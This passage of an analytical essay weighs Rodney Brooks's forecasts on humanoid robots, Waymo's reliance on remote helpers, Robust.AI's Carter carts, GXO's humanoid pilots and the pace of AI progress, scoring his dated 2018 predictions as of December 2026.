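This prediction would be hard to prove wrong, because Brooks allows that hands may improve markedly and still be pathetic, and he gives no number that would settle it. Holson's proposed "humanoid Olympics" would be a better test. Its 15 tasks are ones any eight-year-old can do, such as hanging up a dress shirt that starts with one sleeve inside out, or cleaning peanut butter off one's own hand. If a robot on sale in 2035 could do most of them, it would be difficult to call its hands pathetic.

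He also expects the word "humanoid" to change its meaning. He thinks that within about fifteen years there will be plenty of robots called humanoids, but with wheels for feet, one to three arms, and often simple grippers or suction cups for hands. This change has already begun. Brady (2026) reports in *GXO CEO* that GXO Logistics, which runs warehouses for other companies, counts machines on a wheeled base among the humanoids it is testing. Brooks also uses the word loosely himself. When he says that nobody else has deployed humanoids at scale, he is counting Rethink's two-armed Baxter and one-armed Sawyer, neither of which had legs.

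### The people behind driverless cars

Brooks says the meaning of "self-driving" has already shifted. In 2018 it meant a car that needed no human input after someone gave it a destination, but now it means a car with nobody in the driver's seat, though people elsewhere may be helping it. He expects the same shift with humanoid robots in the home, where he says every company's current plan involves a remote operator.

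His main example is Waymo, Google's sister company and the leading driverless taxi service in the United States. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, published in July 2026, he lists three groups of people who help its cars. Customer agents talk to passengers. Remote staff look through the car's cameras and tell it, for example, to ignore a dead traffic light or turn left instead of right. Gig workers, who find the jobs through an app called Honk, earn around $20 for going out to shut a door that a passenger left open.

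Someone standing in the street has no such influence. In November 2025 a Waymo tried to squeeze past a FedEx truck outside Brooks's house while the driver was unloading a nine-foot pallet that stuck out past the side of the truck. Brooks had to walk straight at the car three times to make it back up. It eventually turned around and left, and he thinks a remote worker had told it to.

The remote staff became a bottleneck on December 20, 2025, when a power outage knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco and stationary Waymos blocked busy intersections. Waymo explained three days later that its cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and some cars stayed stopped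 until staff responded.

In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars that each need one minute of remote help every two hours, about eight operators are busy at any time. If an outage means each car needs that help every five minutes, the company suddenly needs 200 operators.

Waymo said it would give its cars information about outages so they could proceed more decisively. Brooks sees this as removing a safety check because there weren't enough people to do it. That seems a little unfair, since Waymo introduced the check early in its deployment and may reasonably need it less after learning from thousands of crossings. The outage is better evidence that Waymo's staffing couldn't handle a citywide emergency than that its cars can't drive. Brooks's complaint that the companies don't disclose how often their cars request help is stronger. He reports a belief that it is every few miles, but gives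 no source.

### Carter has its helpers on site

Brooks contrasts this with his own company. He writes that Robust.AI has robots "deployed all over North America" and operates none of them remotely. Some customers keep the carts off outside networks, and the rest let the carts send Robust.AI reports that help it spot problems. He says the carts "just work" and that people on site can redirect them.

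The comparison favors Carter because its job is easier than a driverless taxi's. The cart drives on smooth floors in a building it has already mapped, among people who see it every day. If its software can't handle a situation, the cart can usually stop, and a picker will have to walk around it. A taxi that stops at an intersection may block an ambulance, and the company running it can hardly let any passerby take the controls.

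Carter also relies on human help, which the customer's employees provide as part of their existing jobs. This is probably better than relying on a distant control room, because help is seconds away, it doesn't depend on a network, and the number of potential helpers grows with the number of sites. But it makes Carter's autonomy hard to compare with Waymo's. Brooks says the rate of human intervention will determine whether driverless taxis are profitable. The equivalent for Carter would be how many times per shift someone has to rescue a cart, not counting the times they move one by choice. Robust.AI doesn't seem to have published that figure.

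### Humanoids in GXO's warehouses

In January 2026 Brooks listed 12 objections to the claims of humanoid companies. The first was that their robots had not demonstrated any practical work. Some of the companies' leaders were nearly as cautious. Brooks quoted a Wall Street Journal article in which Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, said the company was still trying to figure out how to make a humanoid "that does useful work."

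By late 2026 Brooks's first objection was out of date. Digit had moved more than 100,000 totes, or plastic bins, at a GXO warehouse in Georgia, according to EconoTimes' *GXO Plans Humanoid Robot Rollout at Two More U.S. Sites in 2027* (2026). The robot will also go to GXO warehouses in North Carolina and Tennessee, an expansion that *Humanoid robot deployment expands to two more GXO warehouses* (Peachey, 2026) reports as well. Carrying bins doesn't take much dexterity, but it is real work for a paying customer.

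There are also signs of progress on hands. Patrick Kelleher, GXO's chief executive, told Brady in August 2026 about work on a robot hand that can spread and close its fingers. Brady writes that some humanoids in GXO's operations can now sort lipstick. Kelleher, like Brooks, considers hands far more important than athletics, and he was unmoved by a humanoid that had just beaten Usain Bolt's 100-meter record. *物流巨頭GXO擴大自動化 擬引進千台人形機器人* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, reports that Apptronik's humanoid Apollo reached 96 percent of human efficiency in tests of warehouse tasks such as kitting (gathering the items for a set). If Apollo can sustain that in a working warehouse, Brooks's complaint that humanoids grasp things at a "painfully slow" rate will no longer hold for this kind of job. The variety of the items and how often the robot dropped one would matter as much as its efficiency.

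In November 2026 GXO and Apptronik announced a plan to deploy up to 1,000 Apollo humanoid robots over four years. According to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026), trials in working warehouses will begin in 2027, and each use of the robot has to meet agreed targets for productivity, safety and operations. The first deployment will follow in North America late that year only if the trials succeed. 商傳媒 calls the agreement a letter of intent. GXO has 150,000 employees and more than 1,000 sites, so even 1,000 robots would be only about one per site.

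Koetsier (2026), in *GXO Doubles Down On Humanoids*, takes the plan as a sign of confidence, but notes that GXO has run over 45 humanoid pilots and that its chief executive admits it hasn't yet seen the full return on its investment. Given that record, the plan's conditions look sensible, and they resemble the terms on which Robust.AI rents out Carter. The plan would count heavily against Brooks if Apollos end up walking among GXO's workers without a barrier or picking a wide range of goods at a human pace, but not if a thousand of them carry bins in fenced areas.

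Boston Dynamics' Stretch, which is not humanoid, is doing far more work than Digit. It has a wheeled base, one large arm and a suction gripper, and it unloads boxes from trailers and shipping containers for customers that include DHL. Stretch robots have unloaded more than 50 million boxes, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026). The fleet handles about 800,000 a week, so in a day it moves roughly as many boxes as the totes Digit has moved in Georgia altogether. This compares a whole fleet with one site, but the gap is still very large. Stretch's success also fits Brooks's view that the best recent progress in robot hands has been in suction grippers, partly because companies now choose packaging that suits them.

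### Brooks's own stake

Brooks has a commercial interest in this debate. He sells wheeled robots to warehouses, the same market that Agility and Apptronik are trying to enter, and investors have hesitated over his company because they believed in humanoids. He is open about this and about working with Holson, but his commercial interest very likely affects his tone.

Brooks's business interest doesn't explain his whole argument. He used to promote humanoids himself, and in 1998 he was showing audiences a slide that he now describes as pretty much today's sales pitch for them. In 2026 he recommends that investors instead fund robots that help care for the elderly, which Robust.AI doesn't make. Anyone can check his physics, and a developer could refute his argument about touch by showing a robot that learned to use its hands skillfully from video alone. People outside his company share some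 of his doubts. Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, warns that a demonstration video may show the one success in 100 attempts.

Brooks's interest in Robust.AI probably matters most in how he chooses his comparisons. He judges humanoids against everything their most excitable promoters have promised and Waymo against the strictest meaning of "driverless," but he asks readers to take his word that Carter is reliable. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, from August 2026, he writes that working at scale is orders of magnitude harder than getting "your first few dozen satisfied customers." Robust.AI had little more than 100 carts in use that month and had not yet operated at scale.

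## Brooks's forecasts and how they stand in December 2026

Brooks's list of dated predictions from January 1, 2018, covers self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel. He complained that experts could make wild claims about AI without ever answering for them, so he promised to keep scoring his own until 2050, when he will be 95. The predictions carry three kinds of label:

- **NET** and a year: it will happen no earlier than that year.
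- **BY** and a year: it will happen by then.
- **NIML**: "not in my lifetime," which he defines as not before 2050.

Brooks explained his method in the original post. If nobody has shown a technology working in a lab, he assumes it is a very long way off. If prototypes exist, he assumes it is only a little closer. If something similar is already in wide use and the remaining work is gradual improvement, he thinks it may come fairly soon. This method can still be too optimistic. Engineers defined a new addressing system for the internet, IPv6, in 1996, and there was no technical obstacle to adopting it. Brooks says he would have expected everyone to be using it by about 2010, but at the end of 2017 its share of traffic was still about 20 percent at best.

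Seven of the predictions show how the list has fared:

| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | Brooks's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The popular press runs stories that the era of deep learning is over | BY 2020 | Correct (January 2021) |
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | NET 2023, BY 2027 | Correct (January 2024) |
| A conversational agent with long-term context, in wide use | 2025 | Too optimistic (January 2026) |
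| A robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | NET 2028 | Correct (July 2026) |
| A robot that carries packages from a vehicle into a house, in wide use | NET 2028 | Correct (July 2026) |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 | Correct (July 2026) |
| Driverless taxis with any pickup and drop-off point, in one major city | NET 2032 | Looks fulfilled, but with human help (January 2025) |

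### Which mistakes the list can catch

A NET prediction is wrong only if the event happens before the predicted date, so it still counts as right if the event happens decades later or never. Brooks predicted in 2018 that electric cars would not reach 30 percent of US car sales before 2027. Their share in 2025 was under 8.5 percent. In July 2026 he scored the prediction as correct, while admitting that the date was "probably wildly optimistic."

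Only five of the 14 entries in Brooks's robotics and AI table include a BY date. Three of those five are about what academics or journalists would say, and one of them, that academics would be grumbling about the limits of deep learning by 2017, was already true when he wrote it. So his list of predictions is a good test of whether he underestimates the speed of progress, but not of whether he overestimates it. Brooks recognized this problem by January 2021, when he said he might eventually re-mark NET predictions that still hadn't come true years after their dates.

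Brooks does admit errors in his forecasts. The first prediction he conceded was too pessimistic concerned venture capitalists, who saw through some of the AI hype sooner than he expected. He blamed his frustration with them for the error. He also admits he was too optimistic about conversational agents, because language models still lack a lasting memory of what has happened to them.

A "no earlier than" (NET) prediction is more valuable when other people expect the event sooner, as they did in 2018. Brooks often shows a slide of 20 predictions about driverless cars that industry executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by Brooks's count none has come true, even late.

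The two robot predictions that Brooks scored in July 2026 were not due for another 18 months, but both look safe. Helping an elderly person means getting them in and out of bed, washing them and taking them to the toilet. Brooks says that nobody has demonstrated a robot that can do even one of these tasks repeatedly. He hasn't seen a plausible demonstration of the delivery robot either. The food delivery robots in use today need someone to load them, a customer to unload them and a remote operator for emergencies. By his method, products this far from working in a lab won't be in wide use by the end of 2027. He now thinks both will take much longer than he predicted, partly because he had expected governments to fund more of the basic research.

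### The end of deep learning

The clearest miss is a prediction that Brooks scored as a success. In January 2020 he thought reporters were not quite ready to say that the era of deep learning was over. A year later, in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* (2021), he cited an Economist article about AI's limitations and concluded, "So we are there." But describing AI's limitations is different from declaring the era over, and the era wasn't ending. OpenAI had released GPT-3, the language model from which it developed ChatGPT, in 2020. In the same post Brooks endorsed a comparison of GPT-3 to a Ouija board and wrote that its "random rants" would keep it out of any serious product. He also said he saw no real candidate yet for the next big thing in AI.

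Three years later he decided that the next big thing was large language models. His timing was good, and he guessed correctly that the key idea would already be in print by 2018, as the paper behind these models appeared in June 2017. He says he had no idea it would be language models. At the start of 2023 he was leaning toward neuro-symbolic AI, the mixture of neural networks and hand-written knowledge that Robust.AI had set out to sell in 2019. According to Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions*, he also predicted that month that language models "may find a niche" and that their novelty would wear off.

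Language models are a form of deep learning, and Brooks describes them as the same kind of network with many more layers. It's therefore hard to credit him with predicting both the end of deep learning and its biggest success.

### Predictions that come true with help

In January 2025 Brooks added a category called "hemming and hawing" for things that seem to have happened much sooner than he predicted, but where companies didn't deliver what they had promised. If promoters have lowered the standard, he wants credit for being right about the original one. For example, "flying car" in 2018 meant a car that could both drive on roads and fly, but companies now use the term for electric helicopters that can't drive.

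The category matters most for driverless taxis with free choice of pickup and drop-off, which Brooks had predicted would arrive no earlier than 2032. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo had a service that "looks and feels like this" in San Francisco, eight years early. He did not concede, mainly because people help the cars remotely. Yet in July 2026 he accepted remote help when scoring the 50-city prediction. Waymo was in five cities in 2025 and had promised ten for 2026, so it would have to grow fivefold in 2027 to prove him wrong.

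Accepting Waymo made the 50-city test harder for Brooks, but he still passed. He should apply the same rule to that test and the 2032 prediction, even though accepting Waymo could lose him the point on the 2032 prediction.

Brooks's rule against remote help predates Waymo's success. In a comment added in January 2019, he wrote that "driverless" means nobody in the car "or even operating it remotely." Waymo's staff advise the cars without steering them, and it isn't clear that his wording covers advice. Waymo describes its technology as "always in control from pickup to destination," according to a newspaper column on ArcaMax.

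Brooks has a better defense, though he mentions it second. His prediction specified arbitrary pickup and drop-off points, and Waymo's cars often choose their own. One night in August 2026, a Waymo let him out somewhere other than his house, even after he had spent 20 minutes on the line with customer support. He could use this point to defend the 2032 prediction without arguing about the helpers. Many passengers would probably still say the service he described has arrived, even if they sometimes have to walk half a block.

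### Four speeds

Brooks set out the theory behind his forecasts in August 2026. He thinks people see one process moving quickly and assume that slower ones will keep up with it. Brooks distinguishes four:

| Process | Time it takes | One of his examples |
|---|---|---|
| Research, up to a solid lab demonstration | 10 to 20 years, sometimes much longer | The first model neurons date from 1943, and deep learning took over image labeling in 2012 |
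| Hype | Often months | San Francisco's buses had no ads for AI agents in mid-2025 and were covered in them a year later |
| Deployment at scale | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware | Linux appeared in 1991, and Microsoft adopted it in 2012 |
| Reshaping the economy | Over 50 years of wide use | Electricity in the home, container shipping |

The distinction is useful, but the software figure looks too high. Microsoft sold Linux's main rival, so it had more reason than almost anyone to adopt Linux late.

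A reader asked Brooks whether the cycles are getting shorter, especially with generative AI, so that 20 to 50 years might become 10. Brooks answered that the reader was making the same mistake as everyone in his examples, out of a wish to live at a special time. "There is no reason to assume that this time is different," he wrote. In January 2025 he had answered the same objection by offering to sell people a Second Coming. The many failed predictions are a good reason to start out skeptical, but his reply is mostly about the reader's motives rather than whether AI is spreading faster than older technologies did, which anyone can check.

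### Use, ability and economic effect

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and four years later more than a billion people use AI. This is far faster than Brooks's 20 years. He notes in his own essay that software costs nothing to copy onto existing machines, which partly explains the speed, since people already had phones and browsers.

Brooks could fairly reply that rebuilding a business around a chatbot is harder than trying one, but Robust.AI itself switched to coding agents within a few months.

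The abilities of AI models are growing faster still. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures a model's "time horizon," which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025 this horizon doubled about every seven months, according to METR (2026). In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that it now doubles about every 3.6 months, which would multiply it by ten in a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, most of them in software.

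Completing a task half the time falls far short of the 99.9 percent that Brooks demands of robots. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, points out that the horizon is shorter at 80 percent success but also grows exponentially. Software has another advantage, which is that a model can often try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2, independently of the others, and a checker reliably rejects the failures, then

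chance of at least one success in *n* attempts = 1 − (1/2)^*n*

Ten independent attempts would give a 99.9 percent chance of at least one success. The real figure would be lower, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same hard task. Retrying also works only where failures can be discarded, as a programmer can do with nine bad attempts but a robot helping someone out of a bath cannot.

The most striking result so far came on November 20, 2026, in mathematics, where proofs can be checked almost perfectly. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. It runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer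 check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't make any of Brooks's dated predictions wrong, because none of them was about mathematics. It does count against his January 2025 description of language models as often "essentially looking up the question in the weights," because there was no earlier proof for Claude to look up.

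The proof partly supports Brooks's prediction about language models in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, which runs through 2035. He expects companies to surround the models with mechanisms that keep them "boxed in," and to compete over those mechanisms. He had learned to distrust unchecked answers when ChatGPT gave him detailed instructions for programming an Apple chip that used functions that didn't exist. Lean is the sort of mechanism that would have caught this. The other half of the prediction looks weaker. He said the key to good deployments would be models that can explain which data led to which outputs, but mathematicians can trust the Riemann proof without knowing anything about Claude's training data.

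AI does less well on tasks where there is no way to check the answer automatically. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The economic evidence is more favorable to Brooks. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Brooks would expect such a gap, since a company still has to decide what to build, test it and find people who want it. Still, a 30 percent rise in releases is large for such a new tool. Brooks also likes to cite Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer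 of neural networks, who said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Radiologists now use deep learning, and Brooks says that we need more radiologists than ever. Four years of chatbots is too short a period to test his estimate that reshaping an economy takes 50 years.

### The steam engine comparison

In *Does until it doesn't and doesn't until it does*, published 12 days before the Riemann proof, Brooks (2026) gives current AI more credit than he used to. He writes that neural networks and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, are having "tremendous success after success." But he expects something else to replace them eventually, as has happened with all past technologies, and he compares them with steam. Steam engines, first used to pump water out of coal mines in 1712, went on to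 power factories, trains and ships, and steam turbines still generate much of our electricity. By about 1900, however, steam was no longer the best answer to new problems, and it was no use for airplanes. Since replacements take decades to develop, Brooks wants researchers to work on them now.

This is sensible advice about research funding, but it is little help in predicting the next few years. Steam kept transforming the world for almost two centuries, and Brooks says he doesn't know when today's methods will reach their limits. He also predicts that no clear successor to today's artificial neurons will emerge by 2036, so he expects the current approach to stay in front until at least then. At its present rate, it would improve a great deal in that time.

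Unlike steam engines, AI now does some of the research that improves it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work probably accounted for most of the speedup. This is a reason to think that this time might be different, at least for research on software. The speedup helps a company much less if it has to build carts, ship them and send someone to fix them.

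### Robust.AI on Brooks's clock

Robust.AI has been in business for seven years, but Brooks recalls in *Deployment at scale takes decades* that visual SLAM, which Carter depends on, took about thirty years to start becoming practical. Carter is therefore past the slow research stage and at the start of deployment. Carter Pro launched in 2024, so twenty years of deployment would take it to 2044, and Brooks says that hardware takes longer than software.

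A single company can grow faster than that. Brooks calls SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket his biggest surprise of the past eight years because its launches grew by 38 percent a year throughout, a rate he considers very high for any complex technology. If Carter's fleet grew at that rate from 100 carts in August 2026, it would reach 1,000 in late 2033, more than five years later than at the company's reported pace of doubling every six months. Small fleets can grow much faster than large ones, so the company's figure is believable for now. But Brooks would question a humanoid company that expected to keep up such a pace for long.

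Robust.AI reprints Brooks's five ten-year predictions on its website, in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026* (2026), but neither these predictions nor the 2018 list includes a date for when carts like Carter will be in wide use.
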